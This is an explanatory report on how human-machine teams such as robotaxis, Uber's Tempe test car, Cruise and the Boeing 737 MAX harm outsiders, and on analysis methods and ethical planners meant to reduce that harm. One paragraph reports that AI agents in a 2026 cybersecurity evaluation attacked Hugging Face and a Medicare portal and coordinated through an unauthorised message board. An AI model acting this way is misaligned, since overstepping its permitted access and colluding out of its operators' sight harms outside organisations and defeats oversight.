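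Tick-box fields are probably more reliable than a written account, because the company writes the account. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had run into something or someone. When Jang had a language model read the companies' descriptions, it identified only seven of those 26 crashes as ones where the robotaxi had done so.

### Blocked fire engines and other harm to organisations

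A robotaxi that meets a situation it can't handle may stop in the road to avoid a crash. This lowers the risk to its passenger and to people nearby, but the stopped car may delay a fire engine and endanger a patient several streets away. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews in San Francisco, a number that later rose to 74.

None of these incidents definitively harmed anyone. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If, say, one delay in 500 cost a life, we would expect 74 delays to cause

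74 ÷ 500 = 0.15 deaths

The city would most likely see no deaths, even though the risk was real. Each incident also distracted the crews from the emergency. The reports date from 2023 and don't show how often today's robotaxis get in the way.

Koopman and Widen argue that the usual definitions make this kind of harm easy to miss. ISO 26262 deals with injuries caused by a malfunction, but a robotaxi that stops when in doubt is doing what its designers intended. Koopman and Widen propose a broader definition of loss that includes damage to the car and costs to society.

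Crash statistics also miss blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which someone runs into a stopped Waymo car, but it doesn't count a fire engine delayed behind one, because there is no crash. The San Francisco cases became known because emergency crews reported them. Cities therefore need a separate way for crews to report delays, preferably with the length of each delay and the type of emergency.

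Many cars can also stop at once, a risk that an engineer will miss by assessing one car at a time. Koopman and Widen describe how the mobile phone network overloaded during a concert and many cars were then stranded on a street unrelated to it. They ask what would happen after an earthquake, when the network could fail just as ambulances most need clear streets. A few remote workers could hardly rescue hundreds of cars.

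A car's designers could not practically analyse everything that could go wrong in a city, so Koopman and Widen suggest fixed rules. A robotaxi could leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, even if the software calculates no risk of collision. A company could also keep its other cars away from a street where one is already stuck. These rules would protect the fire service without anyone estimating the harm from each delay.

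Software agents, programs that act on their own, can also reach outside organisations. In 2026, they reached a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) found that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The evaluation organisation METR (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had taken part, coordinating through a message board that nobody had authorised. People had set up the test, but the agents worked mostly with each other, so this was hardly a human-machine team. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. An operator may be the last to know what its system has done, which is a good reason to give outside organisations a direct way to report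 incidents to it.

### Risk shifted onto people who gain nothing

Some external harm is visible only across many incidents. Of the 74 reports from San Francisco, 11 came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. A resident who never takes a robotaxi may still wait longer for an ambulance because of one. In Hansson's terms, this resident is exposed to the risk without benefiting from it or having a say in it.

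The 11 reports from the Tenderloin don't show that robotaxis behave worse there. The district is one of the busiest areas for emergency calls, and more fire engines on the road mean more chances to block one. If about 15% of the city's calls came from the district, we would expect about 11 of the 74 reports to come from there even if robotaxis behaved the same everywhere. Residents would still bear the burden of these incidents. Koopman and Widen criticise companies for continuing to test in the district despite this history.

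Society can also be harmed when a machine works perfectly. Koopman and Widen point out that public transport is much safer than cars. If robotaxis were only as safe as human drivers and drew passengers away from buses and trains, more people would die. Bus companies would also lose income and might cut services that people without a car depend on.

Waymo replies that its service would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% before it caused a net rise in crashes. This doesn't follow from its crash rate. What matters is how many human-driven miles the robotaxis replace. With 80% fewer crashes per mile, robotaxis could drive five miles for every human-driven mile they replace before crashes increased:

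5 miles × 0.2 = 1 mile × 1

A robotaxi that replaces an ordinary taxi stays well within this limit, even if it drives some distance empty between passengers. One that replaces a bus ride might not take any car off the road, in which case all its crashes are additional. Whether robotaxis make a city safer therefore depends partly on how their passengers used to travel, which crash data can't show.

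The appropriate safeguard is an audit of who is harmed. An auditor could count incidents by neighbourhood and type of victim, compare them with robotaxi traffic and emergency calls, and ask who uses the service. The city would also have to be able to act on the results. Koopman and Widen would treat limits on unfair patterns of harm as requirements a system must meet, so a company couldn't justify more harm in one district by pointing to less harm across the city. For now, an auditor could carry out this audit only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage by small areas of each city.

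## How does a failure inside the team harm people outside it?

A mistake inside a team hurts an outsider when the machine errs, its human teammate doesn't catch the error, and someone outside the team is in the way and gets injured. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by multiplying the probabilities of each step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the campus robots cross roads and cycle paths a million times a year. Once in 10,000 crossings, a robot pulls out when it should have waited. The supervisor fails to stop one in five of these robots in time. A cyclist or pedestrian is in the way in one of ten remaining cases, and half of those encounters cause an injury:

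1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1 injury a year

The robots make 100 mistakes and the supervisor catches 80 of them. Of the other 20, two involve a person in the way, and one of those people gets hurt.

Now suppose that the video link to the supervisor's screen becomes slow and blurred, so that she misses half of the mistakes instead of a fifth:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 2.5 injuries a year

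The robots drive exactly as well as before, but they injure two and a half times as many people.

### Two failures with one cause

The calculation works only if one fifth is the right figure for the moments when a robot has made a mistake. An engineer may know only how often the supervisor misses mistakes on average, which can be misleading because whatever confuses the robot may also confuse her.

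Suppose the robot and the supervisor rely on the same camera, and a tenth of all crossings take place in heavy rain, which blurs the picture. Of the robots' 100 mistakes, 80 happen in the rain. The supervisor misses half of the mistakes in the rain and a sixth of those in dry weather. If mistakes were spread evenly over all crossings, she would miss

0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 1/5

This is the same average as before. But most of the mistakes happen when she is least able to see them, so the number she misses is

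20 × 1/6 + 80 × 1/2 = 43

That is more than twice the 20 in the first calculation, and it leads to about 2.2 injuries a year instead of one. An engineer who tested the robot and the supervisor separately could get both averages right and still underestimate the injuries by more than half.

Shared equipment is only one reason the two failures can occur together. A supervisor can also come to over-rely on a machine that seldom errs and watch it less closely. Designers sometimes leave a person to deal with a problem when there is hardly any time left to solve it.

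### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat, who was operating the car, was unhurt. Herzberg had no part in the test, so her death was an external harm.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

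| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as "other", a stationary unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It returns to "other" and plans to steer around her |
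| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, detects an emergency and holds back its braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded its record of where she had been. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the next lane, while she was walking into the car's path.

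Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden stops. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the car didn't alert her when it began. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

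Even without the one-second delay, the car could not have reached its maximum braking of 7 m/s² in the 1.2 seconds it had. The software let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds.

Uber had disabled another safeguard, the Volvo's own emergency braking, during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found in track tests that the system avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

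An attentive operator would probably have had time to stop. When the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 m from where it hit Herzberg. At about 20 m/s and with hard braking, it needed about 22 m to stop, which left

(74 − 22) ÷ 20 = 2.6 seconds

to notice her and brake. NTSB gives a more cautious 1.9 seconds, apparently by subtracting the time needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds, although a braking car takes longer to arrive.

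The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about a third of the driving time. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such use. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of a machine that rarely fails. She had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode. She also deliberately broke the rules by streaming a show, so complacency may not be the whole explanation. But other operators broke the rules too. Uber caught 18 operators violating its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, although it seldom checked the recordings.

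The two failures in Tempe were therefore linked. Uber relied on the operator to make up for the software's weaknesses, but the software usually drove well enough that she had little reason to watch the road.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and ended the one-second delay. The software could now increase braking four times as fast, and it kept its record of an object's movements even when it changed the object's classification. Uber's simulation suggested that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result is plausible, but Uber knew exactly which situation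 the software had to handle.

### Decisions made before the crash

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak safety culture, Arizona's poor oversight and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs among the contributing factors. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) examines the organisation more closely. It analyses 48 public reports on the crash, including official documents, Uber's own reviews and press investigations, and groups the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with what people know) and cultural ones.

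The organisational sources include what Macrae calls "governance gaps" and "competency limits". Uber's test division had no system for managing operational safety and nobody whose main job was to manage it. It could put new software on public roads before the software had passed a defined set of track tests. According to Macrae, operators and other staff who noticed a danger couldn't halt testing themselves.

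He uses "supervisory degradation" to mean the loss of people and procedures that support supervision. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had simplified the recording with a tablet, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it. She also no longer had a colleague who could spot a hazard or tell her to put her phone away.

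The university could make the same mistake by giving each supervisor twice as many robots. If supervisors then missed two fifths of problems instead of one fifth, injuries to outsiders would rise from one to two a year. The university would see the saving in its budget immediately, but could easily attribute the two injuries to bad luck.

Macrae also describes "regulatory voids". Arizona required little of companies that tested automated cars, and federal safety assessments were voluntary. To address a danger that arose partly inside the team, the NTSB recommended that the federal government make these assessments compulsory and that Arizona have experts review each company's plans before issuing a permit.

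Macrae studied only one accident and calls his framework provisional. Some of his evidence comes from press interviews with current and former staff, who may have had grievances. However, the main organisational findings, such as the missing safety manager and the removal of the second operator, also appear in the NTSB's report. Replacing one inattentive operator would have left these conditions in place. Macrae reports that police calculated Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 cm) to get clear of the car, which takes about half a second at an ordinary pace. She could have had that time if Uber had made any of several earlier decisions differently.

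### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

Nobody was in the taxi. Fortune (2024) reports that remote workers in Arizona monitored the fleet around the clock, but no one was watching this car continuously. The taxi and the remote workers formed a team, as Waymo's cars and their remote workers do.

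*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The pedestrian entered the crosswalk against the signal. The taxi accelerated towards her as she crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her.

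She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to Exponent, the car would have avoided her if it had braked at that moment, but it didn't send a braking command for another half second. It hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to move again 0.05 seconds later. Its software had wrongly registered a side collision and started a manoeuvre to get out of traffic, which designers call reaching a "minimal risk condition". One of its cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software didn't identify them. The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if it hadn't stopped because of a slipping wheel.

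The remote workers connected within about five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear that the car had hit someone, but it was already pulling over. In Tempe, the operator had time to act but wasn't looking, whereas here the workers were looking but had no time. If the campus robots left their supervisor no time to intervene, her chance of missing a mistake would be 1, however attentive she was:

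1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 5 injuries a year

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a companion analysis from the same year, proposes that after hitting a pedestrian, a car should wait for remote confirmation before it moves.

 Since the workers connected so quickly, a wait of perhaps ten or twenty seconds might have been enough to prevent the dragging.

The pedestrian's injuries could have come from the Nissan, the taxi's impact or the dragging. Quinn Emanuel's report stresses that none of it would have happened if the Nissan's driver, who fled, had not hit her first. Koopman accepts this but argues that a robotaxi has to respond reasonably to other people's accidents, because they are bound to happen. The team added to the harm even though the first cause lay outside it. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so a search for malfunctions would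 have missed this harm, as it would have missed the blocked fire engines.

Cruise paid for both reports, so they are not independent investigations. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. These limits matter more for establishing who knew what than for the timings, which come from the car's data.

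Cruise also failed to share information internally. The remote contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that one stated reason was its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

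### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. A Lion Air flight fell into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single wrong reading could activate it. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem and switch off the motor moving the tail surface. Lion Air's manuals didn't mention MCAS, which made this harder for its pilots.

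The faulty sensor also set off other warnings, including a shaking control column and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The same sensor thus caused the machine's error and made it harder for the pilots to diagnose, much as rain on a shared camera could mislead both the robot and its supervisor. In September 2019, the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the nose-down movement without these other warnings.

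A different Lion Air crew had faced the fault on the same aircraft the evening before the first crash. They switched off the motor and landed safely, but they left important details out of their report, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. The Ethiopian crew also took the right first step by switching off the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail surface by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

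The dead were 330 passengers and 16 crew members, and nobody on the ground died. If passengers count as part of the team, all of the deaths were internal. If they count as outsiders, 95% were external. If they are treated as boundary cases, 16 deaths were internal, 330 were boundary cases and none were external.

Aviation authorities grounded the aircraft worldwide in March 2019, and the US regulator allowed it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high. It also limited the software's power so that pilots can always counteract it with the control column. Regulators required pilots to train in a simulator. These changes address both the machine's error and the pilots' ability to catch it.

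### How analysts look for such chains

An accident investigator can work backwards from an injury, but a designer has to find the chain before anyone gets hurt. One established method is STPA, the hazard analysis described in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, summarise it in four steps, which the university could apply to its robots as follows:

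1. Define what the analysis should prevent, such as injury to a cyclist.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back. The supervisor sends commands to the robot, and the robot sends her video.
3. List the commands that could be unsafe. The supervisor might fail to send "stop", send it when stopping is dangerous, send it too late, or release the robot too soon.
4. Work out how each could happen. For example, she may send "stop" too late because the video arrives two seconds late.

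The last step leads directly to a requirement, such as having the robot wait at the kerb whenever the video delay exceeds half a second.

Kopeikin and colleagues argue that STPA needs more guidance for teams in which several people or machines share control. They define nine features of such teamwork, including shared authority, transfers of authority and "cognitive alignment", which concerns whether the members have the same picture of the situation. They then look for unsafe combinations of commands. With two controllers who can each give or withhold two commands, there are

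2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations

A third controller raises the number of combinations to 64, so an algorithm automates part of the search. Timing adds more combinations, such as when the supervisor stops steering before the robot starts steering itself.

It is important to consider failures in combination because each can seem acceptable alone. At Uber, engineers could justify holding back the brakes because the operator would intervene, and managers could justify using one operator because the car usually drove well. The dangerous combination was that neither the software nor the operator braked. This is easier to see after the crash, and a list of combinations would have helped only if someone at Uber had acted on it.

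Kopeikin and colleagues tested their categories by classifying 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, from drone light shows to collision-avoidance systems. The systems not yet in service had more of the nine features than those already in use, although the sample wasn't meant to be representative. The exercise shows that the categories can describe real designs, but not that the extended method finds more hazards than ordinary STPA. Their presentation reports no trial comparing the two methods.

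*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) proposes that engineers study the points where people and machines exchange information while they are still designing a system. The analyst draws the activities of the person and the machine side by side, each as a repeating loop of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. She marks every point where one loop feeds into the other, applies a general list of possible failures adapted to the system, and traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

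Part of the list concerns the person, who may use the machine as intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. The rest concerns the machine, including its stability, which is Larwood and colleagues' term for whether a small change in input causes a large change in output. Uber's software would have done badly here, since it kept changing its classification of a woman who was simply walking across a road.

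Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic control assistant that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. In one scenario, the controller can't understand a recommendation in time. She may accept it anyway, which could endanger the aircraft, or she may learn to ignore the assistant even when it is right. A real incident inspired the example, in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. However, Larwood and colleagues don't apply the method to a real system. The method also has no fixed procedure for tracing the effects of a failure, so two analysts could reach different conclusions.

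STPA is a better starting point for analyzing external risk than Larwood and colleagues' questions, because analysts begin by identifying which losses matter, and these can include injuries to people who never use the machine. The questions are more useful later, for examining a particular exchange such as the robot's request for help. An analyst who uses only the questions could trace a bad recommendation as far as the supervisor's decision and overlook the risk to the cyclist.

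Neither method estimates how often a chain will occur. To estimate that, the university needs to know how often its supervisors miss a robot's mistakes under the conditions in which robots make them. It could measure this by occasionally showing a simulated mistake on a supervisor's screen during an ordinary shift, including on rainy evenings, and recording whether she presses "stop" in time.

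## What if protecting the team puts others at risk?

An alert supervisor makes the campus robots safer for both loaders and passers-by, but some safety measures protect one group and put the other at greater risk. For example, a driverless taxi might come round a bend too fast to stop for a pedestrian in the road. Braking and driving straight on would probably kill her, while swerving into a wall would spare her but might kill the taxi's passenger.

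An empty taxi should clearly hit the wall, because a car matters less than a person, and *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* takes the same view. But with a passenger on board, the taxi can protect a person outside only by endangering the one inside.

### What people want from a car they might ride in

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, put such choices to US residents in six online surveys:

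| Survey | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | Approval of the sacrifice averaged 23% when it saved one pedestrian and rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100: 50 for a car that always protects its passengers, 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative |
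| 4 | 267 | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points out of 100 for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as one to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for a law requiring such sacrifices was below the midpoint of the scale |
| 6 | 393 | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100: 59 without such a law, 21 with it |

Most participants would therefore not want the taxi at the bend to swerve to save a single pedestrian. They would want it to swerve to save ten, but would prefer that someone else be the passenger.

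Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone gains if all cars minimise deaths, but each buyer gains by owning one that puts its passengers first. A law could require all cars to minimise deaths, but they warn that it might put buyers off and so lead to more deaths than it prevented. If automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in some country, and requiring them to sacrifice passengers to save more people would prevent another 10 (both figures are made up), a law that delayed the cars by one year would take a century to make up for the deaths during the delay.

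That argument works only if people's survey answers match the cars they buy. The survey participants earned 25 cents each and weren't necessarily representative of the US population. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, since they may not reflect the real situation. In addition, robotaxi passengers buy a ride instead of a car, and they may never think about how the software weighs their lives against other people's.

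Later experiments support the basic pattern. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people to decide as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants' preferences depended strongly on their role, and they tended to protect themselves, though less so as more lives were at stake. In a further experiment, the researchers found no sign that participants were just giving socially acceptable answers.

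Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) found in a virtual driving study, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, that people generally spared the largest number of simulated characters. One version required the driver to sacrifice herself. But the drivers were in no physical danger, so they had less reason to protect themselves than they would on a road.

These dilemmas also tend to treat death as certain. At the bend, the pedestrian might have a 50% chance of dying if the taxi hits her, while a passenger with a seat belt and an airbag might have a 2% chance if it hits the wall. A taxi that swerved would then hardly be sacrificing the passenger, though it would put them at some risk. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians.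 Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choice.

A common objection is that such situations hardly ever occur. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, expect them to make up a small fraction of accidents, and say that a car that often faced them would probably have much worse safety problems. Bonnefon and colleagues concede that their scenarios are unlikely but argue that, with millions of cars on the road, they will still happen.

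Both points are right, but cars distribute risk long before a crash is unavoidable. A taxi that moves half a metre to the left to give a cyclist more room brings its passenger closer to oncoming traffic, and it may do this dozens of times a day. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a survey of a representative sample of Germans about ordinary manoeuvres like this. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This is consistent with the earlier surveys, because accepting a slightly riskier ride doesn't mean agreeing to die.

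### The German rule against sacrificing outsiders

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published rules for automated driving. Under the ninth rule, parties who create mobility risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. For example, an automated taxi about to hit a tree may not save its three passengers by swerving into someone on the pavement.

According to Koopman and Widen, the commission also rejected calculations that offset one life against another in an unavoidable crash, but it allowed that reducing the number of innocent people harmed might sometimes be justified.

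Koopman and Widen suggest a simple way to program something similar. Once the software calculates that the vehicle is likely to hurt someone, it may still brake or steer to reduce the harm, but it may not endanger anyone who would be safe if the vehicle stayed on its current path. The taxi heading for the tree therefore has to stay off the pavement.

Under the same constraint, who gets protected depends on where the car happens to be heading when the danger arises. The taxi at the bend could not swerve into the wall, because its current path spares the passenger. The taxi would have to drive on even if ten pedestrians stood in the road, which is the opposite of what 76% of people in the first survey considered moral.

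Koopman and Widen accept that their constraint is probably not the best for minimising harm. They defend it as a clear, fairly easy-to-implement rule to use until people agree on something better. The constraint prevents a company from deliberately shifting harm onto a bystander, but it can also protect a passenger when that means harm to a bystander.

The German rule is no clearer about the bend. If the taxi drives on to protect its passenger, one could say that it sacrifices the pedestrian, or that she was already in danger and the taxi merely failed to transfer that danger to someone else. The rule gives a definite answer only when the car would have to turn towards an outsider to save the people inside.

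### Does the passenger create the risk?

The case for the rule is that passengers chose to travel by car and benefit from it, while the person on the pavement did not agree to the risk. This is less convincing for passengers who had little choice. An adult who orders a taxi helps put it on the road but doesn't set its speed or write its software, and a toddler in the back seat didn't order it at all.

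Koopman and Widen describe the protected group differently, as people who don't directly benefit from vehicle automation. The toddler benefits from the ride but didn't create the risk, so she could count as uninvolved under the first description but not under theirs.

An adult passenger's consent is also limited. She knows that taxis sometimes crash, but this doesn't mean she has agreed to one that will steer her into a wall to save a stranger. The company could explain this before the ride, but few passengers would read the explanation.

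Bystanders sometimes create risks themselves. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) give the example of a pedestrian who runs in front of an automated car because she knows it will stop. They consider three grounds for holding a road user responsible for a risk: breaking traffic rules, bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road, and having had other options, as the rear driver in a rear-end collision usually has.

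Software can't judge responsibility well in the moment. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that someone may run into the street out of carelessness or because an attacker is chasing her, and a car's sensors may show the same movement in both cases. The pedestrian in the Cruise accident had crossed against the signal, but treating her as the person who created the risk would have been badly wrong, since another car had knocked her into the taxi's path.

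The second ground, bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road, counts against the car however the pedestrian behaves. To estimate injuries, Geisslinger and colleagues calculate how much a collision changes each party's speed:

change in A's speed = B's mass ÷ (A's mass + B's mass) × speed at which they meet

When a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500 ÷ 1,575 × 10 = 9.5 m/s, and the car's by only 0.5 m/s. The pedestrian also has no seat belt or airbag. Even if her mistake led to the collision, nearly all the danger to her comes from the car.

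The company that runs the taxi usually has more influence over the risk than either the passenger or the pedestrian. It could have programmed the taxi to take the bend at 30 km/h instead of 50. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the taxi's braking distance would have been (30 ÷ 50)² = 36% as long. Driving 100 metres at the lower speed would have added about five seconds to the trip. The apparent conflict between two lives in the last second may have begun as the company's choice between safety and a shorter journey.

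The German rule is therefore most convincing as a limit on companies. A company that sells protection to its passengers shouldn't provide it by endangering people who had no part in the sale. This holds whether or not the passengers created any risk.

### A planner that spreads risk

Geisslinger and colleagues built route-planning software that takes the risk to everyone on the road into account. It repeats four steps throughout a drive:

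1. It generates many paths the car could follow over the next few seconds and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is no better option.
3. It calculates a cost for each path at the best available level. The cost normally combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no path is fully valid, only risk counts.
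4. It follows the cheapest path for one short step and then plans again.

Risk is again probability multiplied by harm. Harm is a number from 0 to 1 based on speed, mass, the angle of impact and where the vehicle is hit. It doesn't include age or gender. Since risk changes along the path, the software uses the highest risk along it.

The risk part of the cost has four terms:

risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × inequality + w_M × worst harm − w_B × responsibility

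The weights w determine how much each term matters. "Average risk" is the mean over everyone on the road. "Inequality" is the average difference in risk between two people. "Worst harm" is the most serious injury that could result, however unlikely it is. The last term reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them, but never to zero. (This needs the same averaging as the first term, which the preprint's formula omits. Without it, the software could treat extra danger to a responsible person as an improvement.)

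The first two terms can pull in different directions. Here a car passes a cyclist while another car approaches, with made-up risks in arbitrary units and equal weights:

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Inequality | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Further out | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Furthest out | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

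Software that minimised only the average risk, or only the passenger's risk, would pass close to the cyclist. When inequality is included, the middle path scores better, although the three people's combined risk rises from 9 to 10.

The path in the bottom row leaves the passenger and the oncoming driver worse off than the middle path does and doesn't help the cyclist, yet the software scores the two paths equally. With slightly more weight on inequality, the software would choose the bottom path over the middle one. A fair planner needs a further rule that nobody takes on extra risk unless someone else benefits.

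Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which considers only the risk to the car, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated traffic situations, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest in each group.

The risk to the car was similar with the fair and selfish planners, but the risk to other road users was significantly lower with the fair one. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. They still faced a higher risk than the other groups because a collision hurts them more.

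The simulated accidents gave weaker support. Total harm to road users outside the car was about the same with the fair planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of accidents and partly to errors in the risk model. The other road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

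### Does protecting others cost the passenger anything?

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the same average, inequality and worst-harm terms in a system that learns by trial and error. It earns rewards for making progress and driving smoothly, but has to keep its risk cost below a set limit. They trained it on 1,300 traffic situations recorded by Waymo's cars and tested it on 75 new ones:

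| Limit on risk cost | Risk to the car: fair version | Selfish version | Risk to others: fair version | Selfish version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (strictest) | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.099 |
| 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.157 |
| 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.099 | 0.119 |

The fair version was safer for others than the selfish version at every limit. At the two stricter limits it was also safer for the car, so protecting one did not put the other at risk. At the loosest limit, the car faced slightly more risk than with the selfish version. Software trained without a penalty for risk did far worse for both, with risks of 0.082 for the car and 0.398 for others.

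In one situation, the fair version stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the software trained without a penalty for risk tried to squeeze past. Waiting was safer for everyone, and its only drawback was the delay. Li and Okhrin argue that attention to rare dilemmas can obscure everyday choices like this one.

The differences between the fair and selfish versions are uncertain because risks varied widely between situations. Li and Okhrin also measured success with the same kind of risk estimate they had trained the system to reduce. If the estimate misses a danger, both the training and the test will miss it.

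In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) find a small but real trade-off. They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating risk only from the automated car's point of view. When an automated car moves through another driver's blind spot and cuts in front, its software may predict exactly where both vehicles will go, but the other driver doesn't know this and may react badly.

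Their planner therefore estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. They compared three versions in 683 simulated situations. One minimised the car's own risk, one minimised everyone else's, and one balanced the two. Compared with the first, the balanced version raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

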